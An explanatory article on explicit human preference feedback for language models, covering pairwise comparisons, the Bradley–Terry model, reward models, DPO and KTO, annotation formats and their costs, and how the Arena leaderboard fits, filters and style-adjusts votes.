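# Explicit Preference Feedback: Pairwise Comparisons, Choice Prompts, Annotation Cost and User Fatigue

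## What explicit preference feedback is

Explicit preference feedback is a judgment that a person deliberately gives on the output of an AI system, most often by choosing between two responses. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models, gives an example from February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT each received a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem was in neat rhyming couplets, while the other was looser and played on the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory. A reader who clicks on the better poem makes a pairwise comparison, and the stored record of which poem was chosen for that prompt is a preference label.

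A preference label records only which of two answers a person chose. It does not show how much better that answer was, why the person chose it, or whether it was good, since a person can pick the less wrong of two wrong answers. Developers collect these labels anyway because tasks such as writing a poem have no answer key, and because most people can pick the better of two poems even if they could not have written it.

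*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) counts feedback as explicit when people communicate in order to give feedback, and as implicit when it is a side effect of something they do for another reason. Clicking on the better poem, giving a star rating and giving a thumbs-down are all explicit. Copying a response into an email is implicit, because the person wants an email and somebody else later infers a judgment from the copying. Even a deliberate intervention can be implicit feedback. The survey classes an emergency stop, where a person halts a machine, as implicit, presumably because the person wants to prevent damage, not grade the machine. According to the survey, explicit feedback is easier to learn from, while implicit feedback is often much more plentiful and may carry more detail.

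Some feedback is hard to classify by the test of purpose. Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a response and pick a heart, the "Love" reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls these hearts implicit signals, but by this test they are explicit, because the user is deliberately commenting on one particular response. The implicit label has some basis, since people often used the heart to end a conversation warmly, and some hearts are therefore closer to a goodbye than to a judgment of the response. The paper also counts responses without a heart as negative examples. Unlike the hearts, which serve as positive examples, these are implicit feedback because they are inferred from the user's silence.

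### Who gives the labels, and for what

Preference labels come from three groups of people. Paid annotators provide them under written instructions. Volunteers compare two models' responses and vote on public sites such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena). Ordinary users answer choice prompts, which are requests inside a product to pick between two responses. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a choice prompt from ChatGPT with two responses so similar in content that the example illustrates how noisy such data can be.

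Annotators mostly judge answers to prompts that somebody else wrote, so they have to guess what that person wanted. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the guess may be wrong. People judging answers to their own questions don't have to guess, but nobody has screened or instructed them.

Developers use preference labels for training and evaluation. In training, they change a model so that it produces more of what people chose. In evaluation, they leave the model unchanged and count how often people prefer its output to another model's. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the same workforce for both. They trained InstructGPT on annotators' comparisons, then used the annotators' preferences as the main measure of whether the training had worked. The model might have only learned the tastes of a few dozen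 people, so the team also hired annotators who had supplied no training data. These new annotators preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor at about the same rate as the original annotators did.

### From handwriting to chatbots

Asking people to compare things two at a time is much older than AI. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the practice a theory in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. In one of its examples, a judge looks at two handwriting specimens and decides which is more excellent. Thurstone supposed that each specimen sets off some reaction in the judge, which he named the "discriminal process", and left open whether it was "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical". The theory required only that the two reactions differ on that occasion, and the same judge might decide the other way on another.

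The Bradley-Terry model, the formula that AI developers now use, began in chess. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. It uses a logistic curve to turn a gap in strength into a probability, while the Thurstone model uses a curve derived from the normal distribution. In practice the two usually give very similar results.

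*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to neural networks that learn by trial and error. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which clip was better, that the two were equal, or that they could not compare them. A network trained on these answers then supplied the learning system's reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to specify by hand.

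Other groups tried the approach on text, mainly summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues then applied it to general instructions. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Annotators preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had trained the model with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently.

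### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single number, its score, and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the gap between two scores. If response A has the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

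If the first goldfish poem has a score of 1.2 and the second 0.4, the gap is 0.8. $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, so about 69 out of 100 readers should choose the first poem. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give 0.95. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing because the formula uses only the gap, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

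A probability of 0.69 equals odds of about 2.2 to 1, and under this model odds multiply along a chain. If the second poem also beats a third at 2.2 to 1, the first should beat the third at about 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83, even if nobody has compared those two. Many items can therefore be ranked without comparing every pair.

In practice, the choices are known and the scores are not, so one uses the formula to find the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For chess players, or for models on a leaderboard, this gives a table with one score per competitor. A table does not work for individual responses, because nearly every response is new and people compare it only once or a handful of times. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite scores: however one splits the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Two poems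 that one person has compared once fail this condition because the winner has never lost, so the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite.

Developers therefore fit a function, called the reward model, instead of a table. It is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Because the reward model computes the score from the text, what it learns from one pair carries over to responses that nobody has judged.

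To fit it, they need a measure of how badly its scores match the labels. The standard loss for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives the poems scores of 1.2 and 0.4, which means it gives the first poem a 0.69 probability of being picked. If the annotator picks the first poem, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator picks the second, which had a probability of 0.31, the loss is 1.17. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the poem that was not picked, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so surprising labels move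 the scores more.

A surprising label isn't necessarily a mistake, because readers can disagree. If 69 of 100 readers choose the first of two poems and 31 choose the second, a reward model that scores the first poem 0.8 higher has an average loss of 0.62. The loss would be 0.69 with no gap between the scores and 0.75 with a gap of 2. It is lowest when the gap matches how often readers choose each poem, so a model whose scores are too far apart has a higher loss than one whose gap reflects the disagreement.

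### From labels to a trained language model

Once developers have a reward model, they can train a language model without asking anyone anything more. The language model receives a prompt and produces a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the 31,000 or so prompts in this stage carried no human labels at all. The full objective has a second term:

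$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. The KL term measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data. Its scores mean little for very different responses, so training to maximize them can produce text that reads badly despite scoring well.

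Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result. For any reward function, the best solution to the objective above multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the products so that they sum to one. Solved for the reward, this gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so that term drops out of the gap, and the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:

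$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right).$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen poem by 5 and lowered that of the rejected poem by 3. The implied reward gap is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and the loss is again 0.37. The reward is now implicit in the ratio between two language models' probabilities. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO. Later comparisons slightly favor reinforcement learning methods such as PPO. Lambert puts DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, possibly because DPO learns from stored responses, often from other models, while reinforcement learning uses new ones from the model being trained. Developers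 still use DPO widely because it is much simpler.

### What the formula takes for granted

Both routes, and every leaderboard built on the same formula, rest on assumptions about the people who choose. One is that each response to a prompt has a single stable score, whoever judges it and whenever they do. That score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste. The assumption also implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. Lambert doubts that human preferences work this way, because they drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular in complicated cases. Fatigue and disagreement between people also weaken the assumption. Lambert still regards the formula as a useful approximation that often works well. It seems best treated as a convenient summary of many choices that describes any one person poorly.

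The other assumption is that noise is independent, so that, given the scores, each comparison is like a toss of a weighted coin, unaffected by earlier tosses. The data Ouyang and colleagues collected violated this assumption. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, but all 36 come from one person at one sitting, and many follow logically from the others. When the team shuffled such pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training examples too closely and predicting new choices less well. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in training fixed this. A similar but less visible problem arises when one annotator's standards shift over a long run of comparisons and the developer treats the labels as independent.

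The formula also predicts less noise as the gap between two responses grows, with the chance of anyone picking the worse one shrinking towards zero. Real people make mistakes at some rate however obvious the answer is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was chosen uniformly at random. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95 and would lower the 0.69 for the goldfish poems to 0.67. The 10% rate was the same for every contractor and did not change as they made more comparisons.

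## Pairs, rankings, ratings and thumbs compared

A developer can ask for people's opinion of the two goldfish poems in several ways. In a forced choice, the person reads both poems and must choose one. Some interfaces add a tie button so that people don't have to invent a difference they don't see, but they can also use it to avoid a hard choice. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) left out the tie option in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset, because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences.

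With a graded preference, the annotator also marks how much better the chosen response is. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, according to Lambert. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) discarded every comparison marked with the weakest preference and treated the rest as wins of equal weight. Lambert writes that almost everyone still trains only on which response won, not by how much.

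In a ranking, the person puts several responses in order. Best–worst scaling is a shortcut in which the person picks only the best and worst of a small set, usually four. Ratings and thumbs apply to one response at a time, so the person has to judge it against a standard in their head rather than against another response. In a written critique, the person explains what is wrong or what would be better.

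### How much one answer can carry

An answer drawn from N equally likely possibilities carries log₂ N bits of information, which sets a ceiling for each kind of question.

| Question | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb up or down on one response | 2 | 1 bit |
| Forced choice between two | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice between two, with a tie | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| 1–5 rating of one response | 5 | 2.3 bits |
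| 8-point graded preference | 8 | 3 bits |
| Best and worst of four | 12 | 3.6 bits |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Full ranking of nine | 362,880 | 18.5 bits |

Ranking four responses orders all six pairs among them. Best–worst scaling takes less work because the annotator names only the best and the worst, and *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) points out that this orders five of the six pairs.

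The pairs from one ranking overlap in the information they carry. Ranking four items gives six pairs. Six separate forced choices could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are consistent orderings, because a person who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. The six pairs therefore carry at most 4.6 bits, not 6, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine items carry at most 18.5.

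Repetition also contributed to the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw with shuffled pairs. Each of nine responses appears in eight pairs, so the reward model could be updated eight times on the same text. When a prompt's pairs were kept together, the model scored each response only once, which saved computing time, and was updated once using the average loss over all 36 pairs. Averaging also kept a ranking of nine responses from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

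Real answers carry less information than these maximums. If 90% of thumbs are up, the average thumb carries 0.47 bits, because most are predictable. Mistakes lose even more information, and a person who picks the worse of two responses 20% of the time provides only 0.28 bits per choice about which one is better. An 8-point scale is no improvement if people use its points haphazardly, so the choice of question depends largely on how accurately people answer each kind.

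### Comparing tested against scoring

The usual argument for comparisons is that scores need calibration. One annotator's 4 can mean the same as another's 3, and what an annotator means by a 4 can change over time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that two good labelers often used a scale differently, so the scores had to be normalized. The scores also drifted during training as labelers got used to the model's changing output. In a comparison, the annotator sees both responses, and a strict judge and a lenient one can choose the same response.

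The argument for scores is that a ranking can be derived from them, but scores can't be recovered from a ranking. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues gave this as one reason for using a slider, recorded as 1 to 100, when they asked people from 75 countries to rate chatbot responses for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They accepted that the slider was more demanding and would add some noise. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that scores are guaranteed to be at least as informative as comparisons only if people make the same errors when they score as when they compare.

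*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this in seven experiments, each with 100 participants, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Some participants, chosen at random, gave every item a number, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The rest saw the items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the larger number. The researchers converted the first group's numbers into orderings and counted errors in both groups. For taglines and search results, which have no true answer, "error" means how often participants disagreed with each other.

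| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
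| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring in every task. The accuracy gap was widest for distances between cities, where orderings inferred from scores were wrong 46% of the time, barely better than chance. If errors were equally likely in either direction, each comparison of distances provided about a third of a bit of information, and each ordering inferred from scores provided less than a hundredth. Shah and colleagues concluded that people do not compare two things by first scoring each one mentally. However, the accuracy gap was only two percentage points for taglines, probably the task most like judging a chatbot's writing.

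Scores also show how far apart two items are, which these error rates do not capture. To account for this, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five people at random from each group and estimated the underlying quantities from their answers. Comparisons gave a much smaller squared error than scores for distances (0.17 against 0.33) and a somewhat smaller one for piano notes (0.44 against 0.51). For spelling mistakes the two were nearly equal (0.36 and 0.35). In their mathematical analysis, error falls at the same rate under both methods as answers accumulate, so which method is better depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, not on the amount of data. They advise developers to try both on a few items with known answers.

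There is less evidence about text. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) noted that no systematic study had compared how annotators of generated language behave under the two methods. Comparing may well save less time with text, because much of the work is reading. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about ten seconds per judgment, and comparing was not significantly faster but produced higher agreement. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), a larger study of words and phrases, collected the same number of annotations with each method and found that two groups of annotators produced more similar rankings with best–worst questions than with ratings.

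Asking annotators for a grade as well as a choice seems to take slightly longer. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports 45.2 seconds per example for a binary choice and 52.8 for a five-point scale. Annotators using the five-point scale agreed with each other more (0.72 against 0.67) and were more consistent when they judged the same examples a week later (0.76 against 0.73). Each group had only five annotators, so these differences may reflect who was in which group. The paper was also written mainly to promote another method, based on sliders.

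The NVIDIA data allow a closer comparison because the same annotators rated two responses from 1 to 5 and then stated a preference on a six-step scale. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. A five-point scale is evidently too coarse to register many differences that people notice. Agreement on the raw preferences was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings, after Wang and colleagues removed outlying labels and disputed pairs. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing disputed pairs necessarily increases agreement.

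They then trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse response. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and the one trained only on which response was preferred scored 91.5%. Multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference raised the pairwise model's score to 92.7%, about the same as the ratings model's given the size of the test. The best combination of these methods, training on ratings first and then on weighted pairs, scored 93.7%. Annotators compared the two responses just after rating them, which probably made the two kinds of label more alike.

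When different people rate and rank the same responses, the results can conflict. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a case where the people ranking two responses chose the denser one and called the other dull, but the ratings did not match their choice. The paper attributes such conflicts to systematic effects of the question, not just to carelessness. If so, a developer's choice between ratings and comparisons partly determines which qualities count.

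### What a pair leaves out

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that counting wins can lead a developer to choose the wrong model, because a win doesn't show how much better the chosen response was. Suppose model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B writes slightly better on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the developer should still choose A.

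They prove that no training method can always avoid this problem using wins and losses alone. Two developers may agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their preference labels are then identical, so any method must give both the same model, even if they want different ones.

The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose each response, but frequency is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model treats these two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also have only one label per pair, which doesn't show how often people would choose each response.

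Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labelers how much money the better response would be worth. Five labelers priced more than 25,000 pairs this way, without paying any money. They said pricing a pair took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison, though nobody appears to have timed them. In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices picked the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on which response won.

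The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full dataset. Training on prices barely changed how often the model favored the preferred response (51.6% against 51.1%), but it improved the score when differences with higher prices counted for more (56.7% against 52.8%). On differences of style, training on prices did worse (55.6% against 66.7%). That fits the aim of concentrating on what matters most, but it also shows that prices are not better for every purpose. The researchers suggest that prices would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many labels. That suggestion rests on a simulation in which a reward model supplied exact preference strengths, so it doesn't account for the noise in people's prices.

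Developers may be able to learn something about the strength of a preference without asking another question. *ResponseRank* (2025) presents a method that can use response time as a clue. The method uses only the order of response times within a group, such as one annotator's labels, so a slow reader does not distort the results for everyone else.

NVIDIA's annotators could choose "neither response is valid" when both responses were bad, and Ouyang and colleagues collected 1–7 quality ratings and yes-or-no flags for problems such as made-up facts. A record of only which response won lacks this information. Developers need it more when deciding whether a model is good enough to release than when training the model, because in training, only the gaps between scores for the same prompt affect which response the model should favor.

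A written critique can cover all of this and give reasons, but it is harder to turn into training data. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gave a language model its own first answer and a person's critique, had it write several revisions, and trained on the revision that best followed the critique. Revising from a critique requires a capable model. On a test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%. Reasons do not always help a reward model. When Wang and colleagues trained one to write annotators' justifications before naming the winner, it scored 88.1% on RewardBench, against 90.0% for a version that only named the winner.

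### Learning from single thumbs

The reward-model loss and DPO both need two responses to the same prompt, so neither can use a lone thumbs-up. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for such labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Like DPO, KTO measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's log-probability, $r = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Instead of comparing this with the value for a rival response, it uses a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall from its starting point:

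$$\text{loss}_{\text{good}} = 1 - \sigma\left(\beta(r - z_0)\right), \qquad \text{loss}_{\text{bad}} = 1 - \sigma\left(\beta(z_0 - r)\right).$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $z_0$ at 2, a liked poem whose log-probability has risen by 5 has a loss of 0.43. A disliked poem whose log-probability has fallen by 3 has a loss of 0.38. Neither calculation involves the other poem. The reference point $z_0$ discourages crude changes, because a change that raises the liked poem's log-probability only by shifting the whole model also raises $z_0$. Developers can also give the two kinds of label different weights, which helps when one is much rarer.

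KTO also learns little from a label that strongly contradicts the model, because its loss flattens out at both extremes, whereas DPO makes its largest updates on the pairs that the model gets most wrong. KTO's flatter loss protects against mistaken labels, but it may also keep the model from learning from correct labels that are difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend KTO for thumbs and for noisy or contradictory pairs, and expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent pairs.

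In its developers' experiments with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. After training on one dataset, a model solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. It still solved 50.0% when KTO used only one response from each pair. On another dataset, keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the training data, yet KTO's win rate against reference answers was 63%, compared with 60% for DPO. Each win rate has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the difference does not clearly favor KTO. KTO remains in use, and *MR-Align* (2025) describes adapting it to make reasoning models more factual.

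These experiments do not show that thumbs from real users are as good as comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues made most of their thumbs labels from existing pairs, marking the winner as good and the loser as bad. Even when they discarded one response, the label on the other still came from somebody who had seen both. A user who clicks a thumb in a chat window usually sees only one response and has to decide what counts as good enough.

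## How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena ranks AI models by the votes of unpaid visitors to its website. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues built the site and describe it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). They chose comparisons over scores because such a large group of visitors would not all score by the same standard.

### One vote, from the prompt to the leaderboard

Suppose a visitor asks for a poem about an optimistic goldfish. Two models answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor can vote for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. Arena reveals the names right after the vote. According to its *FAQ*, Arena then draws two new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

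Arena's rankings count only votes made while the models' names are hidden, so they exclude votes from the mode in which visitors pick two named models to compare. In a third mode, direct chat, a visitor talks to one chosen model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has turned 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models since March 2026, and has counted the votes since May. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding.

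Arena then filters the votes. It limits how many votes can come from the most common prompts (the top 0.5%), which removes about 10% of all votes. It also uses a language model to detect conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering, for example by asking its name. These account for less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal.

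In 2024, Chiang and colleagues described a test for visitors who vote abnormally. It measured how unusual each vote was, given earlier votes on the same two models, and combined the results across a visitor's votes. It ran at five random points within the first hundred votes, so that visitors could not tell when they were being tested. The researchers tried it on 25 visitors who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary visitors. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the suspect visitors and wrongly flagged one ordinary visitor. Many of those it missed behaved oddly only some of the time.

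Arena calculates scores from the remaining votes. A new model joins the leaderboard once its score has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

### From Elo to one fit over all votes

Arena at first used the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Each result moves points from the loser to the winner, and an upset moves more points than an expected result:

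$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K\,(S - P).$$

Here $S$ is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, ½ for a tie), $P$ is the result that the current scores predict, and $K$ sets how far one result can move a score. Suppose two models both start at 1000 and $K$ is 32. If the first model wins one battle and then loses one, it ends at 998.5 and its rival at 1001.5. If it loses first and then wins, the final scores are swapped, so the order of the votes determines which model is ahead.

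Giving recent results more weight makes more sense for chess players, who improve and decline, than for a model that stays the same from one week to the next. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024) that scores updated this way never settle, however many votes arrive. Arena therefore switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, so their order has no effect.

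The fitted scores are small numbers, so Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1000 to make them look like chess ratings. As in chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

A model with a 10-point lead over another is expected to win 51% of their battles. A 50-point lead raises that to 57%, and a 100-point lead to 64%. The gap of 0.8 between the two goldfish poems would be 139 points on this scale.

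The gaps between top models are small. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the code behind the leaderboards, includes a sample ranking based on 140,000 conversations that the company released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with 1124 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked tenth with 1061. With a gap of 63 points, voters should still prefer the tenth model's answer to the first's about four times in ten.

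### A worked example with three models

Suppose visitors have compared three invented models, Ash, Birch and Cedar. The last column counts a tie as half a win.

| Pair | Battles | First model won | Second model won | Ties | First model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and Birch | 200 | 90 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Birch and Cedar | 200 | 130 | 30 | 40 | 150 |
| Ash and Cedar | 20 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 16 |

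Birch has the best overall record, winning 240 of 400 battles (60%), while Ash won 126 of 220 (57%). However, half of Birch's battles were against Cedar, the weakest model, which Ash rarely met. Ash also did better than Birch when the two met.

The Bradley–Terry fit accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. It finds the scores at which each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so Birch can be set at 1000, which puts Ash at 1036 and Cedar at 808. At these scores, the formula predicts that Ash will win 55.1% of its battles with Birch and 78.8% of its battles with Cedar. That is 110.2 wins against Birch and 15.8 against Cedar, for a total of 126, which matches Ash's record.

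Ties bring scores closer together. In the battles between Ash and Birch, counting only the 90 wins and 70 losses would put Ash 44 points ahead. Counting each of the 40 ties as half a win for each model reduces the lead to 35. Arena's ranking code treats "both are bad" as a tie, so two excellent poems and two useless ones have the same effect on the scores. Battles that begin in direct chat add no ties, because Arena discards a battle if the visitor skips the vote.

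Arena also gives more weight to battles between pairs that have met less often. In the example, each battle between Ash and Cedar would count ten times as much as any other, which would raise Ash's score to 1039 and lower Cedar's to 804. A model may do better against one opponent than its other results suggest, and unweighted scores then depend on which pairs met most often. The weighted scores estimate what the scores would be if all pairs met equally often. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the weights would make no difference in the long run.

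The weights also make the scores noisier, because 20 battles in the example now count as much as 200. The 95% confidence interval for Ash's lead over Birch widens from about ±42 points to about ±56. With or without the weights, the votes don't reliably show that Ash is better. When Arena introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025, its published intervals also widened, and more models were tied.

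### From scores to ranks

A confidence interval shows how much a score might have differed if Arena had received different votes. Arena used to calculate its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the votes, refitting the scores to each one, and measuring how much the scores vary. In July 2025 it replaced this with a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation.

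Chiang and colleagues note that intervals of this type remain valid even if the Bradley–Terry model is only an approximation. In that case, the intervals describe the best-fitting scores, not a true strength. They also account only for chance variation in the votes, so if the voters differ from the people a developer cares about, more votes will narrow the interval without correcting the difference.

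The interval also determines how precisely Arena can rank a model. Since November 2025, Arena has published a rank based on the score alone and a range of ranks called the rank spread. The best rank in the spread is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above this model's. The worst rank is one more than the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of this model's.

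In the sample ranking of ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval ran from 1118 to 1131. No other model's interval overlapped it, so its spread covered only first place. OpenAI's o3 was fourth with 1079 points and an interval from 1073 to 1086. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval was entirely above o3's, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash's was entirely below it, so o3's spread ran from second to ninth.

Before this change, Arena published only the best rank a model could have. This made a model unlikely to appear worse than it was, but several models could share a high rank simply because their scores were uncertain.

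### Which models meet

A battle between two models of very different strength adds little information because the result is easy to predict. Chiang and colleagues therefore proposed choosing pairs according to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about each pair's result. They tested this with simulated votes based on 213,576 real ones. Random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates for all pairs to a given precision, while their rule needed 4,400. The reduction was much smaller for the overall scores, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

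Later rules were simpler and also served other purposes. Under its May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, and a weight of 1 after that. It gave the top ten models a weight of 3 so that visitors would often see good answers. Arena has since dropped these fixed weights. Released models now usually have an equal chance of selection, but Arena adjusts this to protect the leaderboard and improve visitors' experience. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the policy, gave the example of selecting new and leading models more often.

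Every battle includes at least one released model, and at least 20% of battles are between released models only. Arena states that its weights keep the scores unbiased whatever the chances of selection. The weights can correct for pairs that meet rarely, but when two models never meet, the ranking depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that their results against shared opponents are enough to compare them.

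### Separating style from substance

A voter may prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted, and not because its content is better. In August 2024 LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a way to estimate this effect. LMSYS is the research group in which Arena began. The method, called style control, adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{left wins}) = \sigma\left(r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}} + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\right).$$

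The four $z$ values measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The fit estimates the coefficients $\gamma$ from the votes together with the models' scores. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the length coefficient accounts for that advantage, and a model gets less credit for winning with long answers. The resulting scores estimate how models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

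Arena divides each difference by the total for the two answers before a final scaling step. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process), this gives 20/1020, or 2%. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it gives 20/60, or 33%, because the same 20 tokens matter far more in short answers.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after such scaling, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of battles between otherwise equal models. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent advantage of lists therefore arose because answers with lists are usually longer.

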